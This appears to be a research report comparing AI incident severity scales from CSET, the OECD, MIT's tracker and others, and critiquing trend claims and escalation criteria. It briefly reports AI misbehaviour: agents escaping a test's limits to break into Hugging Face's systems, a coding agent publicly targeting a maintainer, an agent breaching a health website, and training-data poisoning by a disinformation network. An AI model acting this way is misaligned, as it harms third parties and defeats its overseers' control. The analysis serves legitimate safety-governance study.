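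The most worrying part of the event is that AI agents got past the limits of a test and broke into another company's systems, and none of these ratings for actual harm reflects that. If the agents had done the same thing to a replica of Hugging Face inside OpenAI's network, they would have shown much the same ability but harmed almost nobody, and the event would have rated close to the bottom of CSET's and MIT's severity scales.

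CSET's 2021 scale partly addresses this problem because it counts harm that nearly occurred. But a rater would have to identify a specific worse outcome that was close to happening, and evidence that agents *could* do more damage doesn't show that they nearly did. The OECD's "serious AI hazard" fits better because it requires only that the event could plausibly lead to a serious incident. The table gives both this label and "AI incident" because the OECD's reporting form lets someone tick both. But the hazard category is so broad that the label doesn't show that this event was unusual.

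The nuclear scale, INES, is more useful for events like this because it raises an event's level when safeguards fail, even if nobody is harmed. An AI database could also record which safeguards failed, such as the isolation of the test environment or the monitoring that should have detected the agents sooner. That would describe the loss of control without anyone having to guess what the agents might have done next.

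### Converting one rating into another

Researchers who want to combine the databases need to convert ratings from one scheme to another. Every conversion between two of the five schemes loses information, because researchers can't always recover the original rating from the converted one.

The OECD's classes can be converted into the monitor's severity values. Ordinary incidents, serious incidents and disasters all become "AI incident", and both kinds of hazard become "AI hazard". The conversion can't be reversed, because "AI incident" doesn't show which of the three classes an event came from.

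CSETv1's harm levels are also fairly close to the monitor's values. A harm event corresponds to an incident, while near misses and issues correspond to hazards. This mapping works for all three cases here, but it would fail for a case that involved only discrimination, because the OECD would class it as an incident while CSETv1 would record no tangible harm.

Converting CSET's 2021 scale to MIT's seems the most natural conversion, since both have five levels and MIT says it based its scale on CSET's work. To test this conversion, the table matches the levels in order, from lowest to highest.

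| Incident | CSET's 2021 scale | Converted to MIT's scale | Under MIT's own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg's death | Severe (level 4) | Severe (4) | Substantial (3) |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Severe (level 4) | Severe (4) | Severe (4), or substantial (3) if repayments were lower |
| Hugging Face break-in | Moderate (level 3) | Substantial (3) | At least minor (2), depending on the cost |

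The conversion is wrong for Herzberg's death, the case with the clearest facts. It may be right for the other two, but only if the repayments and the cost of the break-in were large enough. Because these ratings come from reading the definitions, the result tests the criteria, not the ratings that annotators or the tracker gave.

CSET's "severe" level corresponds to at least three MIT levels, so shifting every "severe" incident down a level wouldn't fix the problem. If Herzberg had survived with grave injuries, CSET's rating would still be "severe", but MIT's score for physical harm would be 2. If the car had just missed her, CSET's rating would again be "severe" and MIT's score would be 1.

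The two scales can rank incidents in opposite orders. If AI signalling software nearly caused two full trains to collide, the event would be "critical" on CSET's scale, well above an accident in which a robot breaks someone's arm. On MIT's scale for physical harm, the broken arm scores 2 and the near collision scores 1, so renumbering the levels can't reconcile the rankings. Researchers could first exclude near misses using a separate CSET field, but CSET marked that field "unclear" for 44 of its 100 incidents.

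It is easier to convert facts into ratings than to convert one rating into another. One confirmed death makes an incident at least "severe" for CSET, "serious" for the OECD and a 3 for physical harm on MIT's scale. A rater can therefore assign all three ratings from CSETv1's count of deaths, but none of them from its harm level. Rating the Dutch scandal would require different facts, including how much the families repaid and how many people the algorithm had singled out by nationality. CSETv1 has no field for either number.

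## What the severity ratings have been used for

Researchers have used severity ratings to describe how AI harm is changing, to design new reporting forms and to test rules for which incidents should be reported to governments. Only the work on trends relies on ratings already stored in a database. Researchers working on forms or reporting rules mostly write a new scale or apply an existing one themselves.

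### Trends in severity

The main claims about rising severity come from the MIT tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of reported incidents with moderate and high scores in several categories of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Over the past five years, a growing share of these incidents has involved malicious actors, such as scammers. The Initiative also reports that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" scores each year.

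MIT doesn't state how many incidents are behind these trends, although users can explore the data in interactive charts. The threshold is also unclear because "moderate" and "high" aren't names of levels on the tracker's scale, so a reader can't tell whether a moderate score is a 2 or a 3.

The wording may be left over from an older scale. According to *Incident Tracker* (2025), a note on the 23 June 2025 update, severity scores used to run from 0 to 10 and now run from 1 to 5. The developer reclassified all the older incidents, so the current data shouldn't mix the two scales. But anyone comparing copies saved before and after that date could mistake the change of scale for a fall in severity. The change may also make the errors in Mylius's April 2025 spot checks look less serious, because if he used the older scale, a gap of two points was a fifth of the range rather than half.

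The claimed near-doubling from 2023 to 2024 refers to the number of reports, which can double because people report more. The AIID had 77 incidents soon after it opened in November 2020 and 759 in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. By 23 June 2025 its incident numbering had reached 1116. The database grew by about 15 incidents a month in its first four years and by nearly 40 a month in the following nine months. The second rate may be slightly too high, because the numbering can have gaps.

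These totals count incidents by when editors added them, not when they happened, so they can't show exactly how many incidents the database had for 2023 and 2024. But editors were adding incidents much faster during the period when they would have been recording those from 2024, which alone could explain much of the increase. If the database had 100 incidents from 2023, of which 20 passed MIT's threshold, and 190 from 2024, of which 38 did, the number of severe incidents would have almost doubled while their share stayed at 20%. MIT would need to publish the share to show that the typical incident was getting worse.

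Even the share could rise without any increase in harm if news coverage became more detailed, because MIT counts incidents that score highly in *several* categories. A single short article about a scam may mention only the money. Ten articles might also describe the stolen data and the victims' distress, so the model could give the same scam higher scores in more categories.

The claim of an increase every year since 2012 is weaker still. McGregor began work on the database in late 2018, so people added the earlier incidents afterwards, partly from lists they had kept themselves. A dramatic failure from 2012 is much more likely to be on those lists than a minor one, and many failures of both kinds are probably missing.

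The OECD has tried to correct for the growth in reporting. In a January 2026 conference talk, it reported that the number of AI incidents in its monitor was rising but was stable as a share of all the AI-related events the monitor detected (OECD, 2026). By November, it noted on the monitor's home page that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. These figures suggest that more news about AI explains much of the growth in incident counts. They cover incidents of every severity, so they don't directly contradict MIT's claim about severe ones.

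A fall in incidents' share of AI news doesn't mean that AI is getting safer, because AI news also includes product launches, lawsuits and investments. If companies launched twice as many products and the number of people harmed stayed the same, incidents would make up a smaller share of the news.

MIT's finding about malicious content has a different problem. "Negligible" includes incidents with no harm of the relevant type, so the proportion of negligible scores depends on how many incidents involve malicious content. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. Many of these are presumably deepfakes. If 20 of 100 incidents involved fake images one year and 50 of 100 did later, and every fake scored a 3, negligible scores would fall from 80 to 50 even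 though the images were no worse. The data supports the claim that malicious content has become more common among reported incidents, but not that it has become more severe.

MIT warns that patterns in the tracker are only indicative and need further analysis. The November 2026 page with the findings about image generators lists five findings in all, none about severity.

The OECD's monitor gives less information about severity than the tracker does. In November 2026, for instance, the OECD classed as incidents both Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs and an AI assistant's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. Each adds one to the total. The abstract of the OECD's February 2026 paper on trends in media-reported incidents doesn't mention severity. The paper tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can fall if coverage of other themes grows faster, even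 when the number of people harmed rises.

TIME reported in January 2026 that Mylius is working with the AIID and the AI Governance Taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact on a framework for better interpreting such data. The framework borrows techniques from disease surveillance, which suit the problem because epidemiologists have long had to work out whether a rise in reported cases means more illness or more testing. This documented borrowing concerns how to interpret reports, not how to grade harm.

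### Sorting by the highest score

A policymaker who wants to find the worst incidents can sort them by their highest score in any category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative provides a ready-made search for incidents in which malicious actors caused "severe or catastrophic" harm. It lists the most severe first and includes only incidents that scored at least 4 in some category. Mylius doesn't claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so the order can be misleading, as two invented incidents show. The scores use MIT's published criteria.

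| | Attack on a hospital | Theft from a shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An attacker tampers with dosing software and 60 patients die | A thief copies the names and addresses of 1.1 million customers |
| Physical harm | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 4 |
| Highest score | 3, substantial | 4, severe |

The search would return the theft and leave out the 60 deaths. Lowering the threshold to 3 would include the hospital attack, but the theft would still rank above it. Adding the scores wouldn't help, because the total would be 4 for the hospital and 5 for the app.

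A better approach is to set a separate threshold for each category, which MIT's charts allow. A researcher might select every incident rated 3 or higher for physical harm or 5 for privacy. Choosing those thresholds is still a value judgment, but the researcher makes it openly and can explain it to readers.

Using the highest score also makes false "severe" ratings more likely. Suppose the language model has a 1% chance of wrongly giving a 4 or 5, independently in each category. With ten categories, the chance that an incident gets at least one false "severe" rating is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With the current 13, it is about 12%. If none of the 1,600 incidents were truly severe, nearly 200 would still appear in a search for severe cases. The actual error rate is unknown, but even an accurate model would produce some false alarms, and they matter more when severe incidents are rare. When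 using the search, it is worth reading the model's explanation for the score that put an incident on the list.

### Severity in new reporting forms

Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene, who work for the Indian government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, have proposed a standard set of 30 fields for AI incident databases. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, they define incident severity as "the level of impact or seriousness of the incident". That is close to a dictionary definition, so most of the guidance comes from their examples for telecommunications and energy:

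- Critical: major nationwide outages or complete system failures
- High: significant disruptions or major service degradation
- Moderate: regional outages or partial service degradation
- Low: minor interruptions or brief slowdowns

These examples would help a phone company separate a national failure from a slow connection, but they don't cover every combination of size and duration. A nationwide outage that lasts five minutes could be rated critical because of its reach or low because it is brief, and a regional outage that lasts a week has no obvious place above "moderate".

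The levels also describe what happened to the service, not to the people who depended on it. If an AI system cut the power to one hospital and ten patients died, the outage might rate only "moderate" or "low". Agarwal and Nene include eight separate fields for harm, including physical, psychological and economic harm, which could record the deaths. These types of harm don't have their own severity levels, so the deaths wouldn't raise the overall rating unless the person filling in the form went beyond the examples.

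Agarwal and Nene present severity as a new field because they compared their schema with only two databases, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, and found it in neither. For the AIID, they counted only seven basic fields, such as the title, the date and the alleged developer, and overlooked the taxonomies, where CSET's first severity scale had been available since July 2021. For the same reason, they list psychological harm as missing from the AIID, although CSET's annotators had recorded it. They don't cite CSET, but they do cite the OECD's 2023 survey, which reprints CSET's scale.

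Their comparison is further evidence that the AIAAIC Repository has no severity field, although they note that only premium members could see its data on harm. Their level names closely resemble those of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws as low, medium, high or critical. They name no source for the levels, so this is another resemblance without a documented link.

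CSET took a broader view of severity in a policy brief on mandatory reporting. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, list what governments should ask for, including the type of harm, its causes, technical details of the AI system and existing safeguards. They include seven "severity factors":

- level of severity
- remediability, or whether anyone can repair the harm
- distribution of harm
- size of the exposed population
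- duration
- frequency
- optionality, which presumably means whether people could have avoided the AI system

In the Dutch benefits scandal, these factors would have captured much that a single rating leaves out. Repaying the money can't undo the removal of children from their families, for example, and parents who needed childcare benefit couldn't choose a different tax office. A researcher could use these facts to rate the scandal on several scales, or to compare it with another case without using a scale.

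Heather Frase also co-wrote the 2023 CSET framework, which left severity and spread for later. The 2025 list partly covers both by separating the level of severity from the number of people exposed. But "frequency" has more to do with risk than with severity as engineers usually define it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once a day instead of once a year, each piece of advice is no worse, though the total harm is likely to be greater. Combining all seven factors in a single score would lose the distinction between how bad a harm is and how often it happens.

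Dixon and Frase let regulators decide how detailed the answers should be and whether to use multiple-choice questions, written answers or rating scales. This makes the list adaptable, but two regulators could both follow it and still collect severity data that can't be compared. CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that aren't apparent when a company first reports an incident. Several of the factors would need this follow-up, including how long a harm lasts, which nobody can know on the day it starts.

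The list draws on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Dixon and Frase took the seven types of harm from the OECD's survey because they found the OECD's categories the most functional and comprehensive of those they examined.

They would require companies to report incidents and near misses, but prefer voluntary reporting for hazards. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the intersection. Under CSET's 2023 framework, a car that ran a red light at an empty intersection was only an "issue". The 2025 definition also covers harm that someone prevented, whether or not the intervention was atypical. The same events would therefore produce a higher count of near misses under the 2025 definition than under the 2023 framework.

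### Deciding which incidents to escalate

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Most of the team belongs to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. The criteria form a flowchart with three outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

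The team started with 27 possible criteria and kept those that recurred in established reporting systems and that officials could realistically apply. The table lists the main models the team names.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI contribute to the incident, and how certain is this? | All the systems compared; confidence labels from the AIID and the World Health Organization (WHO) |
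| 2. Scope | Does an existing rule exclude this kind of incident, such as a military one? | Exclusions in existing regulation |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did its developer lose control of it? | WHO health regulations, nuclear and cybersecurity rules |
| 4. Pattern | Do recent incidents share a root cause? | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, Basel II banking rules, a cybersecurity framework |
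| 5. Harm | What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5? | MIT's harm categories and severity scale |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the harm require several countries to work together? | Health, cybersecurity and finance |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Health, cybersecurity and finance |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? | Aviation's Annex 13, EU rules on industrial accidents, Basel II |

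These borrowings are much better documented than those in most severity scales. The WHO rules, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. Criterion 3 applies the same idea to AI. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, governments should know before anybody is hurt, while a severity rating based on actual harm would still be "negligible".

The ordinary route to "escalate" requires an incident to score at least 4 on MIT's severity scale and have cross-border effects. An incident with cross-border effects but a lower score gets an alert. The team tested the criteria on ten cases, mostly from the AIID.

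| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| An exposed database leaked email addresses and access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot use was linked to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
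| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network tried to plant disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

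Severity played a smaller part in these results than one might expect. The military case was discarded as out of scope, regardless of how many people the attacks killed. The school shooting was discarded because AI could have been used to detect the danger but didn't cause it. Gomez and colleagues say the two Russian cases were escalated because of a combination of pattern, spread and irreversibility, and the espionage case under the rule for immediate escalation. It isn't obvious which of that rule's three conditions the espionage met.

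That leaves the Grok images and the psychological harm as the only cases in which the team credits the severity test with the decision, and its account of them is inconsistent. It says both passed the test once the assessors considered many small harms together, but elsewhere it says neither reached level 4 in any category under MIT's numerical criteria, although each scored 3 in several. A 3 isn't enough under the framework's rules, so on those scores both cases should have received an alert, and only three of the ten would have reached "escalate".

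The assessors may have been right to escalate the Grok cases anyway. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The main harms were distress and loss of dignity, for which the severity scale had no suitable criteria. MIT has since added psychological harm to the tracker's categories, which might help, but the framework has no rule for combining several scores of 3 into a more severe rating.

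The Moltbook case shows more clearly how a severity test can work alongside other criteria. Researchers found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in the exposed database. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 for severity, but the team thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had used the tokens. The case led to an alert under the near-miss criterion, which keeps potential harm separate from actual harm instead of combining them in one score.

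Ten cases are too few to estimate the framework's error rate, and one AIID record, number 968, appears in both Russian cases. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases, wrote the criteria and judged the outcomes, so the test wasn't blind. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different decisions and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

They also argue that severity scales fit some harms badly because the scales assume a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no single accident to rate, and it crosses borders all the time. If crossing borders were enough to trigger escalation, governments would be alerted constantly, but otherwise they might never hear about the problem.

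The team's solution comes from finance. Banks expect some fraud, so they monitor their losses and escalate when these exceed a set limit. AI developers could similarly report when signs of psychological harm rise well above their usual level. They wouldn't have to decide how severe any one conversation was, but they would first have to agree on what to count. Developers also hold most of the data, and a developer that sets its own baseline could choose one it is unlikely to exceed.

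### Legal deadlines and thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must notify the authorities of an incident that meets the Act's definition of "serious", which depends on harms such as death or serious damage to property rather than on a severity scale. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than two, ten or 15 days after learning of the incident, depending on the harm. Because of the postponement, these deadlines should matter in practice only from December 2027 and August 2028.

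The deadlines don't rank the harms by severity, so a researcher who used them as a severity scale would put many incidents in the wrong order. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible power failure and ten days for a death, although most people would consider the death worse. A likely reason is that other countries or companies may be able to limit the damage if they hear about a failing power grid quickly.

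Other laws set numerical thresholds. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, refers to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. DORA, the EU law for financial firms, includes thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. A company can check most of these against its own records, but high thresholds exclude many harmful incidents. For example, a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims would fall well short of California's threshold.

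A score from the MIT tracker can't show whether an incident crosses these thresholds. Level 3 for physical harm covers 1 to 99 deaths, so California's threshold of 50 falls in the middle of it. The $1 billion threshold falls within level 4 for financial loss, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. Regulators would need the number of victims or the size of the loss, which would make the score unnecessary.

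### Whether regulators or insurers act on the ratings

We found no published example of a regulator or insurer acting on a severity rating from any of these databases. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because insurers rarely disclose how they set prices and officials may use a database without citing it. The documented users are researchers. For example, Giudici and colleagues analysed the tracker's scores statistically, and Gomez and colleagues used MIT's scale to rate their ten cases themselves.

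Mylius described the tool in April 2025 as a proof of concept, and in November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still collecting accounts of how people use the tracker. Its developers hope it will help policymakers, but basing decisions on its scores would be risky because nobody has systematically validated them.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance as one possible use of incident data. An insurer needs to know how often a type of failure happens and how much it costs, but severity levels are too broad for estimating the cost. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a level 3 loss on MIT's financial scale, meaning a loss between $1 million and $100 million. Its expected annual loss could be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million. The paper mentions a scam that cost $25.6 million, and that figure is far more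 useful to an insurer than a score of 3. To estimate the probability, the insurer would also need to know how many companies were exposed to similar scams and lost nothing, which the databases don't record.

The same paper argues that independent databases lack industry and government support, and often lack the information needed to prevent repeat failures. Most of the AIID's leading contributors come from civil society. Eight of the nine safety-critical US industries that the paper examines have reporting systems beyond independent databases. A regulator with its own reports would have less reason to rely on ratings that volunteers, students or language models derived from the news.

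Governments respond to individual incidents. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The regulator will require companies to report incidents quickly and will be able to penalise them. The OECD monitor's record lists the harm types as "public interest" and "reputational" but gives no severity value, and nothing in it suggests that a database rating influenced the decision.
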